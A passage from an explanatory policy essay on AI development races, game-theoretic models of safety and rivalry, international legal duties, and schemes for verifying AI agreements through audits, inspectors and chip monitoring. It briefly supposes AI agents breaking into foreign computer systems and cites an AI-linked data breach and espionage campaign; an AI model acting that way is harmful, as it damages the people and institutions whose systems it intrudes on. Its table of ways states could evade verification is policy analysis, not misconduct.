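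In the simplest version, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by the maximum capability *μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, an expected loss equal to the size of the cut times 1/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*). If that number is above 1, teams choose full safety. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time.

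Armstrong and his co-authors also derived formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. For a maximum capability of 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
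| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. Knowing rivals' capabilities also makes the race more dangerous, because a team that learns a rival is close has a reason to take risks. However, extra teams can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats many rivals.

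When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. The second team can overtake a leader with safety *s* only if its own safety is lower by more than the lead, so winning would be worth at most *s* minus the lead. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*, where *e* is the second team's enmity towards the leader. The second team will not try to overtake as long as *s* is no greater than the lead divided by *e*. For example, a leader that is 0.3 ahead of a rival with an enmity of 0.5 can keep its safety as high as 0.6 without being challenged. This is the simplest form of the argument that a larger lead allows the leader to be safer.

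Nobody can measure enmity or *μ* in the real world, so the percentages are not forecasts. The results also depend on the strong assumptions that the smallest advantage decides the race and that each team chooses its safety level only once.

### How much luck and observation matter

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the first assumption. In their model, two states compete for a dangerous military technology, and performing better makes a state more likely to win but does not guarantee it. A number they call decisiveness determines how much a lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A state that is 0.1 ahead in performance wins 52 per cent of the time at a decisiveness of 1, 73 per cent at 10 and 99 per cent at 50.

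The risk of disaster usually rises with the decisiveness of the race, because cutting corners gains a state little when luck mostly determines the winner. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in very decisive races. In less decisive races it is safer, because states that find they are far apart compete less. In one example, the switch happens at a decisiveness of 6, where a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time. The danger grows if the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, as an AI laboratory's accidents might. Each state then receives only part of the benefit of its own safety, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

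Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the late 1950s to illustrate the danger of not knowing a rival's capabilities. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States rushed to build its own, and by 1961 it discovered that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. But this was largely a race to build more of a weapon that both sides already had, which Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish from a race to invent something new. The example shows that a government can race because it wrongly believes a rival is ahead, but it does not test their model.

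*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when states use a technology before they have learned to make it safer. According to the paper, a state that is behind will wait if the rivalry is moderate or its own technology is too weak to give it much chance of winning. If the rivalry is bitter and the state is only somewhat behind, it may gamble. In that case, the shared risk falls if the state catches up. The paper also finds that making a technology safer can increase the risk of disaster. Suppose a weapon has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster and no government dares to use it. If engineers reduce the chance to 10 per cent and a government then deploys it, the risk rises from zero to 10 per cent.

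The second assumption, that teams choose their safety level only once, matters just as much. AI companies and governments can watch one another and change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that do this continuously. Each chooses how fast to develop its technology, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by keeping level with safety research.

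They found three possible outcomes, depending on how great the risk is:

- If it is low, the firms only race. Both earn more that way, because they count their own lost profits and not the harm to anyone else.
- If it is high, a firm gains by slowing down even if its rival races, so racing is no longer an equilibrium and pacing is.
- If it is in between, racing and pacing are both equilibria. As in the assurance game, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone.

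Both outcomes are possible when the rate of disaster is between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, where *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the maximum speed of development, *α* is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and *β* is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. If *g* is one half, *α* is 2 and *β* is 1, these boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both boundaries and so makes pacing easier.

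Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a company can hide a new model for months, it can build up a larger lead before its rival responds. In the middle range, pacing therefore lasts only if the delay is short enough. Knowledge made races more dangerous in the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, but their teams choose a safety level only once and cannot react to what a rival then does. Openness is more useful when a rival can respond to a broken promise, which is one reason people who want an agreement on AI care so much about verification.

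Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. A government that counts its citizens' lives as well as lost income has more to lose in a disaster than a firm does, which should make pacing easier. But it may also fear military defeat, which a model of profits does not capture well.

A simpler game shows how the same race can move from one case to another as the danger grows. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each of two developers is either always safe or always unsafe. If unsafe development carries a maximum risk of disaster below about 51 per cent, both are unsafe in equilibrium. Between 51 and 92 per cent, they can settle on either choice, and above that both are safe. The payoffs imply that both would be better off safe once the risk passes 13 per cent, so between 13 and 51 per cent they are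 in a prisoner's dilemma. A disaster harms only the developer that was unsafe. If it also harmed the other developer, the dilemma would begin at a lower risk.

### Which AI risks fit which case?

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Scott Barrett sorted global public goods by whose efforts are needed to supply them. A public good is something everyone can enjoy without leaving less for others. His categories help show which AI problems need an agreement, and among whom.

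| Type of public good | Example outside AI | Possible AI counterpart | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | Deflecting an asteroid | Inventing a reliable way to control advanced AI, and publishing it | One capable state |
| Weakest link | Eradicating polio | Preventing publication of a model that helps people make pathogens | Every state whose companies could publish one |
| Aggregate effort | Slowing climate change | Reducing accidents by AI agents | As many developers' states as possible |
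| Mutual restraint | Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons | Not building a system that nobody could control | Every state able to build one |
| Coordination | Agreeing on international time | Using one format for reporting incidents | Any states that want to compare reports |

Goods that a single best effort can provide need the least cooperation, because one state may gain enough to pay for the effort alone. But several capable states may still wait for one another to pay, as Anomaly (2009) points out in a review of the book. Coordination is also fairly easy once states have chosen a standard, because a state that uses a different one mostly inconveniences itself.

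Preventing publication of a dangerous model resembles the assurance game if precautions require little sacrifice. One country's failure can undo every other country's precautions, so a state has little reason to restrain its own companies if it expects a foreign company to publish anyway. Unlike polio eradication, prevention does not yet require every country to cooperate, because only a few could produce a frontier model. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) notes that cooperation on safety may therefore depend on a few decision-makers, and that cooperation should not make the leading developers and their governments less accountable.

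Each developer's AI agents add to the total number of accidents, so one country's precautions reduce that total even if other countries do nothing. Whether a government will take those precautions alone depends on how much they cost. Requiring companies to keep agents in a secure test environment may cost so little that a government would do it just to protect its own hospitals. Delaying every new model by a year would cost far more, and much of the benefit would go to people in other countries, so a government might not do it alone.

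Restraint is the hardest kind of cooperation to achieve on AI if governments think the forbidden system would give them a large advantage. Each government is then most tempted to build the system when all the others hold back, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, suggests two ways to make cooperation easier. As Anomaly recounts, the treaty imposed trade sanctions on countries that stayed out once enough others had joined. This penalised free riders and reassured the countries that took part. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which set limits only for wealthy countries, did neither. But Anomaly adds that the chemicals Montreal banned had fairly cheap substitutes, while clean energy was expensive. In the two-state example, technology that cut the cost of being careful from 15 to 8 would turn Case A into Case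 B, and the states would no longer need a treaty.

Research that makes AI safety cheaper could therefore partly substitute for an agreement. One obstacle is that a government may not want to share such research with a rival, because of what Blomquist and colleagues call the entanglement of safety and capability. For instance, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army.

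### How decisive is winning?

The race models assume a prize worth risking a disaster for, and political leaders often talk as if AI offered one. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Trump has repeatedly said that the leading nation "wins", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

There is some reason to doubt that being first in AI would give a country a decisive or lasting advantage. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but this did not stop the Soviet Union from consolidating its control over eastern Europe. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were only about four months behind the leading models in May 2026, which suggests that leads in AI have been brief so far. If AI systems greatly speed up AI research, however, a lead of a few months might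 grow instead of shrinking. Nobody has shown that this would give one country a permanent advantage, but a government can fear coming second without being sure that it would.

The United States and China may have different goals. ABC News describes American companies as pursuing the most capable models, while China seeks wide adoption of cheaper, open ones. A country that mainly wants customers loses less by releasing a model a few months late, although it also has a reason to keep publishing its models.

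Turobov, Coyle and Harding argue in *Moving beyond competition* that the zero-sum story about AI threatens international stability. This is plausible, since governments that wrongly believed in a decisive prize would take the same risks as if it were real. But their evidence comes from 714 documents of the United Nations, the World Trade Organization, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and NATO, and China does not belong to the last two. The documents can show that international organisations have compatible ideas about AI, but not that Washington and Beijing would compete less if they told a different story.

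### Does a lead buy safety?

In his September essay, Amodei argued both for slowing AI development and for slowing China in particular. According to ABC News, he wanted the United States to keep its restrictions on sales of advanced chips, but said that pacing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation. One argument for combining the two is that a lead gives the leader time. Epoch AI estimates that American developers have been seven months ahead on average since 2023. With a lead of that size, they could spend three months on extra tests and still be four months ahead.

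But a company's lead over its domestic rivals may be much smaller than its country's lead over other countries. OpenAI may be seven months ahead of its Chinese competitors but only a few weeks ahead of Anthropic. If so, delaying a release by three months would put it behind Anthropic. American companies can use the national lead to delay releases only if they all wait, which probably requires a rule from their government.

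The government also has to be willing to use its lead for safety. On 14 September 2026 Trump wrote, "We are leading China, and all others," but he opposes stronger regulation, saying it could let China overtake the US. A government that never considers its lead large enough gets no safety from it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a leading firm sometimes pauses to let its rival catch up, because both firms will then pace themselves. It does this only if safety research is not too far behind, and otherwise it races and accepts the risk.

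Efforts to widen a lead can also increase enmity. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's formula, a leader 0.3 ahead of a rival with an enmity of 0.5 can maintain a safety level of 0.6. If it restricts the rival's supply of chips and extends its lead to 0.4, but enmity rises to 0.8, it can maintain only 0.5. The numbers are invented, but China's reaction to Amodei suggests that the effect is real. China's foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* called his proposals a "Cold War playbook". These statements don't show an effect on safety, however, and China might have competed just as hard without the restrictions.

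A lead in AI development is therefore most likely to improve safety if it is large, the leading state's government makes its companies use the extra time for safety work, and the state behind cannot or will not take risks to catch up. The lead does not prevent accidents in the state that is behind.

### Which case fits the United States and China?

All the models above assume that both sides know a disaster would hurt them. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reports that scientists from China and Western countries have publicly agreed that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks and have called for emergency agreements between states. Governments have been less clear about the danger. Before Trump's September 2026 meeting with Xi Jinping, Samm Sacks said the two leaders could make cooperation politically easier simply by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries, according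 to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

This acknowledgement matters because none of the three cases covers a government that sees no danger. Suppose one state in the assurance game believes that being lax adds 1 percentage point of risk instead of 10. It will not give up 8 to avoid losing 1, even if it completely trusts the other state. It needs evidence of the danger, which neither penalties nor reassurance can replace. If Trump means it when he calls the threat of human destruction a hoax, the American government is in this position on the most extreme risk, though not necessarily on cyberattacks or biological weapons.

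The United States and China have each taken some precautions without waiting for the other. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models. Since 2023, China has required security assessments for many public generative AI services, though largely to control political content. This is consistent with Case B, in which each country gains enough from modest precautions to take them alone. Neither national government has ordered its developers to slow the training of more capable models, which would be a much greater sacrifice.

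It is harder to tell whether expensive precautions fit the prisoner's dilemma or the assurance game, because governments that distrust each other behave the same way in both. The games differ in what each government would do if it were certain that the other would be careful. Trump's talk of winning suggests that the United States might use China's caution to get further ahead, as in the prisoner's dilemma. But his warning that regulation would help China is also consistent with an assurance game in which he expects China to race.

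China's position is also unclear. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, said in September 2026 that China and the United States had a growing need to cooperate on AI. But asking for cooperation doesn't commit a state to anything, and a state in a prisoner's dilemma would also want its rival to hold back. Actions are better evidence, and some of them suggest more competition. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the same week that the United States should develop more open-source models to counter China's. If American companies did this at the frontier, more developers would be able to publish a dangerous model.

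One government could learn more by adopting a precaution that the other can observe and offering to keep it for as long as the other does the same. If the other government believed the offer and still took advantage of it, that would suggest a prisoner's dilemma. If it matched the offer, the two might only have lacked reassurance that the other would cooperate. A refusal would be ambiguous, because the other government might have doubted either the promise or the danger.

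## What kinds of cooperation would follow, and could they be checked?

A government that offers to match another's precautions has to find out what those precautions are and whether the other government is actually taking them. States already have some duties to one another over cross-border harm, and decades of experience in counting nuclear material, rating one another's aviation authorities and phasing out dangerous chemicals. Proposals for AI borrow from all of these. The mildest would give governments a common scientific report, while the most demanding would put foreign inspectors inside data centres.

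### What states already owe one another

In the 1920s and 1930s a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, sent sulphur dioxide into Washington State, where it damaged farms and forests. An arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible. It ruled in 1941 that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, to cause serious injury by fumes in another state, if clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury.

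In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, held more broadly that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". Mines in Albanian waters had killed more than forty British sailors. Nobody proved who had laid them, but the judges concluded that Albania must have known about them and should have warned the ships.

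This rule fits some AI incidents better than others. If the American government knew that a company's agents kept breaking into foreign systems and did nothing to stop them, the victims' governments could invoke *Corfu Channel*. Australia would have a much weaker case over the Medicare breach if, as seems likely, only OpenAI knew about it at first. Australia would also have to show that the breach violated its rights. France holds that breaking into another state's computers can violate its sovereignty, while Britain denies that any separate rule of sovereignty forbids this.

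In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, published articles on preventing cross-border harm from hazardous activities. Under these articles, a state should authorise such activities in advance, assess their risks, and notify and consult the states they might affect. The commission's definition of risk includes a low probability of disastrous harm, which is how many people describe the risk from frontier AI. But the articles apply only to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". An engineered pathogen would have physical consequences, although a criminal's decision would come between the AI model and the outbreak. The theft of a database probably would not. The articles are not a treaty, so they bind states only where they reflect customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as binding.

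The International Court of Justice extended the duty to prevent harm in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. The court held that the duty also covers harm that builds up from activities in every state, even if nobody can work out a particular state's share. Some governments had argued that it covers only direct harm, such as fumes drifting over a border. A state must act with due diligence, and it must do more when the harm is likelier or more serious. It must regulate private companies, enforce the rules and actively look for scientific information about the risk. The court also found that states have a duty to cooperate, because "unco-ordinated individual efforts by States may not lead to a meaningful result".

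That is very close to the second step of the argument about AI, but the opinion is not binding and concerns environmental law, and a cyberattack causes no pollution. A lawyer could try to derive a similar duty for AI from the general principle in *Corfu Channel*. However, the judges called the risk from climate change "indisputably established", and nobody could say that of the gravest risks from AI. It might help the lawyer that, according to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, the opinion says a state fails in its due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". *Handle with Care* (Coco and Dias, 2023) applies due diligence to AI, but McIntyre warns in *The Current State of Development of the No Significant Harm Principle* that even in environmental law it can be uncertain what the standard requires in practice.

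States have agreed on more specific but less binding norms for computers in general. In 2015 experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China and Russia, adopted eleven voluntary norms, and the UN General Assembly called on all states to follow them. Under these norms, states should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for wrongful acts by computer, should respond to requests for help when someone attacks another state's critical infrastructure, and should encourage people to report weaknesses in software. The norms cover AI-assisted attacks because they do not depend on the attacker's tools, but they are much less clear about espionage such as the GTG-1002 campaign. States also disagree about whether any of this is already law. The Netherlands considers due diligence binding in cyberspace, while Britain and Israel have not accepted that it is.

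These duties are hard to apply when nobody can tell where the harm began. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, warns that it may be impossible to link some AI systems to any particular jurisdiction, and concludes that states need some collective action. Marques (2026), in *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace*, says that the complexity of the models states use in cyber operations creates new legal problems. Victims may also go without compensation. According to Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, researchers have worked much more on preventing harm from AI than on who should pay for it afterwards, particularly when the harm crosses borders.

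The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, and countries outside Europe can join. Governments that join must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still comply with international law, and the treaty does not cover national defence at all. It also exempts research on systems not yet in use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty might therefore cover an experiment that gives an agent access to the open internet. For private companies, each government can choose between applying the treaty's rules and taking other suitable measures.

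*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that exemptions like these recur in the AI rules of the countries it covers. Governments often do not publish their rules on military AI, so outsiders cannot tell whether a rule is secret or does not exist.

### Shared science and early warning

A duty to cooperate leaves open what form cooperation should take. Information is the easiest thing for states to share, and it could help persuade a government that sees no danger. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, proposed an intergovernmental commission that would establish a scientific position on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI. The report by Bengio and colleagues already does part of this work. States give up almost nothing by taking part because they can ignore the findings, which is also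 the proposal's weakness. Global emissions are far higher now than in 1990, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first report. Ho and colleagues add that a commission on AI would have little research to assess and need to resist politicisation.

Reports of accidents are more immediately useful. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet Union told nobody abroad, and workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later. States adopted a convention on early notification that September, and it took effect in October. If a nuclear accident may affect other states, the convention requires a state to notify them immediately and tell them when and where it happened.

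A similar agreement on AI could have spared Australia most of the 84 days it waited to hear about the Medicare breach, but only if a national law also required companies to report to their government, since a government can pass on only what it knows. States would have to give up some secrecy and accept some embarrassment. The weakness of such an agreement is that AI incidents can be easier to conceal than nuclear accidents, which radioactive fallout eventually reveals. OpenAI agreed that Australia might never have found the breach by itself.

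### Common tests

Governments that test the same model separately, by different methods, waste money and may reach different results. They could instead agree on methods and accept one another's findings, which is called mutual recognition. Electrical goods are already tested in a similar way. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) explains that testing bodies under the International Electrotechnical Commission review one another's work, and countries may not repeat a test that another has done. Developers would save time, and small countries would benefit from expertise they cannot afford. But each state would give up the right to check for itself, so it would have to accept the mistakes of its least careful partner.

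Such mistakes are likely. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, report that nobody yet knows how to make AI evaluations valid, reliable and comprehensive, and that small changes in a question's wording can greatly alter the result. They quote the British AI Security Institute's view that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A model can also gain new abilities when someone gives it more tools or trains it further, so a test result from one country may not hold in another. States could sensibly begin by recognising limited findings, which would be worth much more than a general verdict that a model is safe. One such finding might be that a model failed to help novices with a certain laboratory task under stated conditions.

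Companies are adopting international standards before governments agree on rules. CEPA, a think tank, reports that firms without clear official rules are turning to two Geneva bodies, the International Electrotechnical Commission and the International Organization for Standardization. The AI video company Synthesia, for example, says that standards gave it a structure for managing risk and protecting data. Such standards help customers compare suppliers, but a well-managed company can still build a dangerous model.

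### Certifying countries

A country that shares information and recognises foreign tests can still let its own developers do as they like. Trager and colleagues want to deter this, and they model their approach mainly on civil aviation.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum safety standards and audits whether each government supervises its own airlines properly, but does not inspect the airlines itself. Its audits cover eight critical elements of a state's oversight system, according to ICAO's *USOAP REPORT 2022 2024*. ICAO cannot ground airlines, so national regulators impose the penalties. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) puts a country in Category 1 if its aviation authority meets the standards and in Category 2 if, for example, the authority lacks the necessary laws or expertise, according to FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*. Airlines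 from a Category 2 country can keep their existing services to the United States but cannot start new ones, as *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA)*, a summary of the programme, explains.

The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) lists Bangladesh and a group of eastern Caribbean states in Category 2 as of April 2025. The FAA downgraded even Mexico, a large neighbour, in May 2021, and Mexican airlines could not add American routes until the agency restored the rating in September 2023.

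For AI, the scheme would work as follows:

1. A group of states sets up an International AI Organization, which works with national regulators to agree on minimum standards.
2. Each member puts the standards into its own law. Trager and colleagues suggest licences for three things: developing or releasing a model trained with more than about 10²⁴ calculations, being a company that trains such models, and running a data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data centre may not sell computing power to an unlicensed developer.
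3. The organisation audits each country's laws and its ability to enforce them. National regulators inspect the companies, though a country without a capable regulator can ask the organisation to do the technical work.
4. Certified countries refuse to import products that depend on AI from uncertified ones. They can also refuse to sell them chips.
5. In a stronger version, a country has to write these trade restrictions into its law before it can receive a certificate.

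The last step is meant to solve an old problem with international agreements, which is that each government would rather leave the burden of punishing rule-breakers to the others. Harack (2024), in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, says that the stronger version reverses this, because the restrictions apply automatically and governments would have to act together to avoid enforcing them. He also counts it as an advantage that states could set up the scheme without a treaty. But Trager and colleagues concede that if one of the largest markets left, others might follow.

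Certified states would no longer be free to regulate below the minimum standard or to trade with uncertified states without restriction. But they would not have to let foreign inspectors into their laboratories, which matters a great deal to states whose companies have secrets to protect.

The comparison with aviation is weakest at step 4. An aircraft has to land at an airport, where an official can turn it away. But a product may depend on AI in ways that even its seller does not know, because an engineer used a model to write some of the code or design a part. Customs officers could not detect this. The restriction is easier to enforce against a chatbot or a cloud service, but it has little effect on open-weight models.

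The scheme also needs members with large markets. The FAA's ratings are effective because airlines want to fly to America, and few countries have a market that AI companies want as much. But Trager, Kreps and Harack admit in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that powerful states have less in common on AI than on aviation. They also leave out systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes, which they expect to need a different approach.

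Middle powers, meaning countries with substantial economies but few frontier developers, could make up for their size by jointly setting and enforcing one condition for selling AI in any of their countries. If the European Union joined with Japan, Britain, South Korea, Canada and Australia, the group would have roughly 760 million people, most of them in rich countries. A developer could ignore a demand for prompt incident reports from Australia alone much more easily than the same demand from the whole group.

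However, every member would have to keep enforcing the group's conditions. If the group shut out a popular model, each member would be tempted to readmit it to attract businesses that wanted to use it. The United States might also threaten tariffs or cut off the group's access to the best American models. Under this pressure, the group could probably maintain a modest condition, such as reporting incidents within three days, but probably not a demand that developers stop training more capable models.

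### A convention first, protocols later

States that agree on a problem but not on the details can sign a framework convention, which sets general goals and a procedure. Members add specific duties later in separate protocols. Cass-Beggs and colleagues chose this route for their tiers of risk. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, also think a framework convention may be the most workable kind of treaty for AI, but they recommend a hybrid with a wide scope and definite obligations from the start where states already agree. These obligations might include reporting serious incidents.

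Governments sign such a convention because joining requires little of them at first, and for the same reason they may never go further. The climate convention dates from 1992, but the Kyoto Protocol, the first to set binding limits on emissions, did not take effect until 2005, a gap of thirteen years, which is longer than large language models have existed.

The ozone treaties were much faster. In 1985 the Vienna Convention committed its members to little more than research and cooperation. Two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, which required them to cut production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals. The cheap substitutes and the penalties on trade with outsiders both helped, but other features of the treaty are just as relevant to AI.

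Under the Montreal Protocol, governments could measure what they had promised to reduce. Only a small number of companies made CFCs, and the protocol defined a country's consumption as what it produced plus what it imported, minus what it exported. The treaty could also keep up with the science. Members can agree to faster cuts for chemicals already on the list, by a qualified majority vote if necessary, and the new schedule binds every member without having to be ratified again. An AI treaty based on computing power would need a similar way to update its limits, because better methods let developers get more capability from the same amount of computing power. Scholefield and colleagues found one proposal to review such limits every year and another to review them every couple of months.

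Poorer countries also had reasons to join. They got ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid the additional costs of switching to substitutes. Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified the protocol. Ho and colleagues suggest that an international AI partnership could similarly attract countries by offering access to advanced systems. They acknowledge, though, that a general-purpose system that helps a hospital may also help a weapons programme.

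The Montreal Protocol has no inspectors and relies on governments to report their own figures, but scientists can check those figures independently by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues found that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although every country had agreed to stop producing it by 2010. The next year another team traced at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

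Unlike the production of ozone-depleting chemicals, a secret AI training run releases nothing that a laboratory in another country could detect by sampling the air. The economics also depend on what the treaty forbids. Refrigerator owners do not care which chemical their refrigerators use, so manufacturers could switch without losing customers. Similarly, a model that has passed a safety test is a close substitute for one that has not, so a rule requiring tests might spread as the ozone rules did. But a developer forbidden to build a more capable model has nothing equally valuable to sell instead.

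### An agency with inspectors

In 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed an international authority for the most powerful AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Finland, Norway and others have since called for an institution to deal with frontier AI.

The IAEA was founded in 1957. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and let the agency check it. Inspectors weigh and measure the material, put seals on containers, install cameras and compare what they find with the country's accounts. They aim to detect promptly if enough material for a bomb has gone missing, which is about eight kilograms for plutonium. Countries accepted this partly because the treaty promised them help with nuclear power and partly because it reassured them about their neighbours.

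Before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while inspectors visited only the sites it had declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency then gained wider powers in countries that agreed to them, including visits to more places and tests for traces of nuclear material. It also began to consider intelligence from governments. According to Trager and colleagues, it persuaded governments to share intelligence by limiting access to a few staff who signed secrecy agreements. Inspections did not stop North Korea, which expelled the inspectors in 2002, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

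An AI agency would have a harder task than the IAEA for at least three reasons. First, the treaty lets five countries, including the United States and China, keep nuclear weapons and accept inspections only voluntarily. The United States and China are the two countries that most need inspecting in AI. Both can also veto action by the Security Council, to which the IAEA reports violations. The IAEA reserves places on its board for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and Trager and colleagues suggest the same for AI. Reserved places might persuade the two governments to join, but would not make them comply.

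Second, the amount of computing needed to train a dangerous model keeps falling, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb is the same as in 1970. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a dangerous model that takes 10,000 chips three months to train now would need about 1,000 chips for the same period in two years and 100 in four.

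Third, an inspector who examined a training run closely might learn how to copy it, whereas weighing uranium reveals little about reactor design. Even so, researchers believe some states used the IAEA to acquire technical secrets.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a less centralised version. Above a threshold of computing power, an international network of national AI safety institutes would audit a developer's models, security and management, and could order the developer to pause if the risk was unacceptable. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is the most demanding. It would ban large-scale training and require members to accept continuous checks on how they use their chips at declared sites. Inspectors could measure power, heat and network traffic. They could also slow the connections between chips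 so that a data centre could run existing models but not train large new ones. States would give up the right to decide how to use some of their most valuable machines. The agreement would achieve little if the United States or China stayed out, and it would still have to deal with undeclared machines.

### What could inspectors check today?

The fullest account of verification, the ways of checking an agreement without having to trust the other side's word, is a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. It divides the task in two. Inspectors have to establish that a country's chips did what the country says they did, and that it has no other large collection of chips. The paper identifies six largely independent sources of evidence:

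- Security features inside the chips could record traces of what they did.
- Devices on the cables could intercept the data passing between chips.
- Sensors could measure physical signs of activity, such as power use.
- Whistleblowers could report violations.
- Inspectors could interview staff.
- Intelligence agencies could gather information as they do now.

The last three need no new technology, so they are the closest to being ready. Nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a forbidden project and how loyal they are. Suppose each of those people has an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that somebody does is 87 per cent with 100 people, but only 33 per cent with 20. People who fear the same government are unlikely to act independently, so the real chance of discovery is lower than these figures.

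The technical methods could give stronger evidence. An operator might declare that 10,000 chips spent 90 days training one model. Computers that both sides trust would repeat randomly chosen parts of the work and compare the results. Meters would estimate how much work the whole site had done, to see whether the declared run accounts for all of it. If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, the declared run used about 3 × 10²⁵ calculations. But if the meters can be wrong by 10 per cent, the operator could hide about 3 × 10²⁴, which is three times the amount at which Trager and colleagues would require a licence. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get round these methods until engineers improve them substantially.

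Counting the chips at a declared site would be relatively easy. Inspectors would watch what goes in and out, as American inspectors did outside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk from 1988 to 2009, under successive treaties. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this as highly feasible within two years and says a data centre's existing fences and cameras would probably be enough if both sides could monitor them.

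| What to check | Best available evidence | How a state could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Large AI data centres | Satellite images, power connections and intelligence | Disguise the building, or spread the chips over many small sites |
| Stocks of chips | Sales records, and counts and cameras at declared sites | Smuggle chips, or make them secretly |
| Declared training runs | Staff testimony now, and later repeated calculations and sensors | Give false code or data, or hide a second run |
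| Small training runs | Tips from insiders | Use ordinary computers that nobody monitors |
| Better algorithms | Tips from insiders and published research | Keep the idea secret |
| Copied models | Signs that somebody is using one | Carry the file away on a drive |

Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Smaller projects would be harder to police. A training run of 10²⁵ calculations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, would occupy 10,000 of these chips for 29 days. In the same time, 100 chips could reach 10²³, the limit in one of the treaties that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, and a single chip could reach 10²¹, the lowest limit they found. Policing a treaty with that lowest limit would require watching individual computers everywhere.

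Checking compliance also does not show that the rule was a good one, since a model could stay below a limit on computing power and still be dangerous. The equipment itself could be abused to leak a company's secrets or give one government control over another's machines, much as Ball feared for inspection features inside chips. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of the equipment to enforce the rules.

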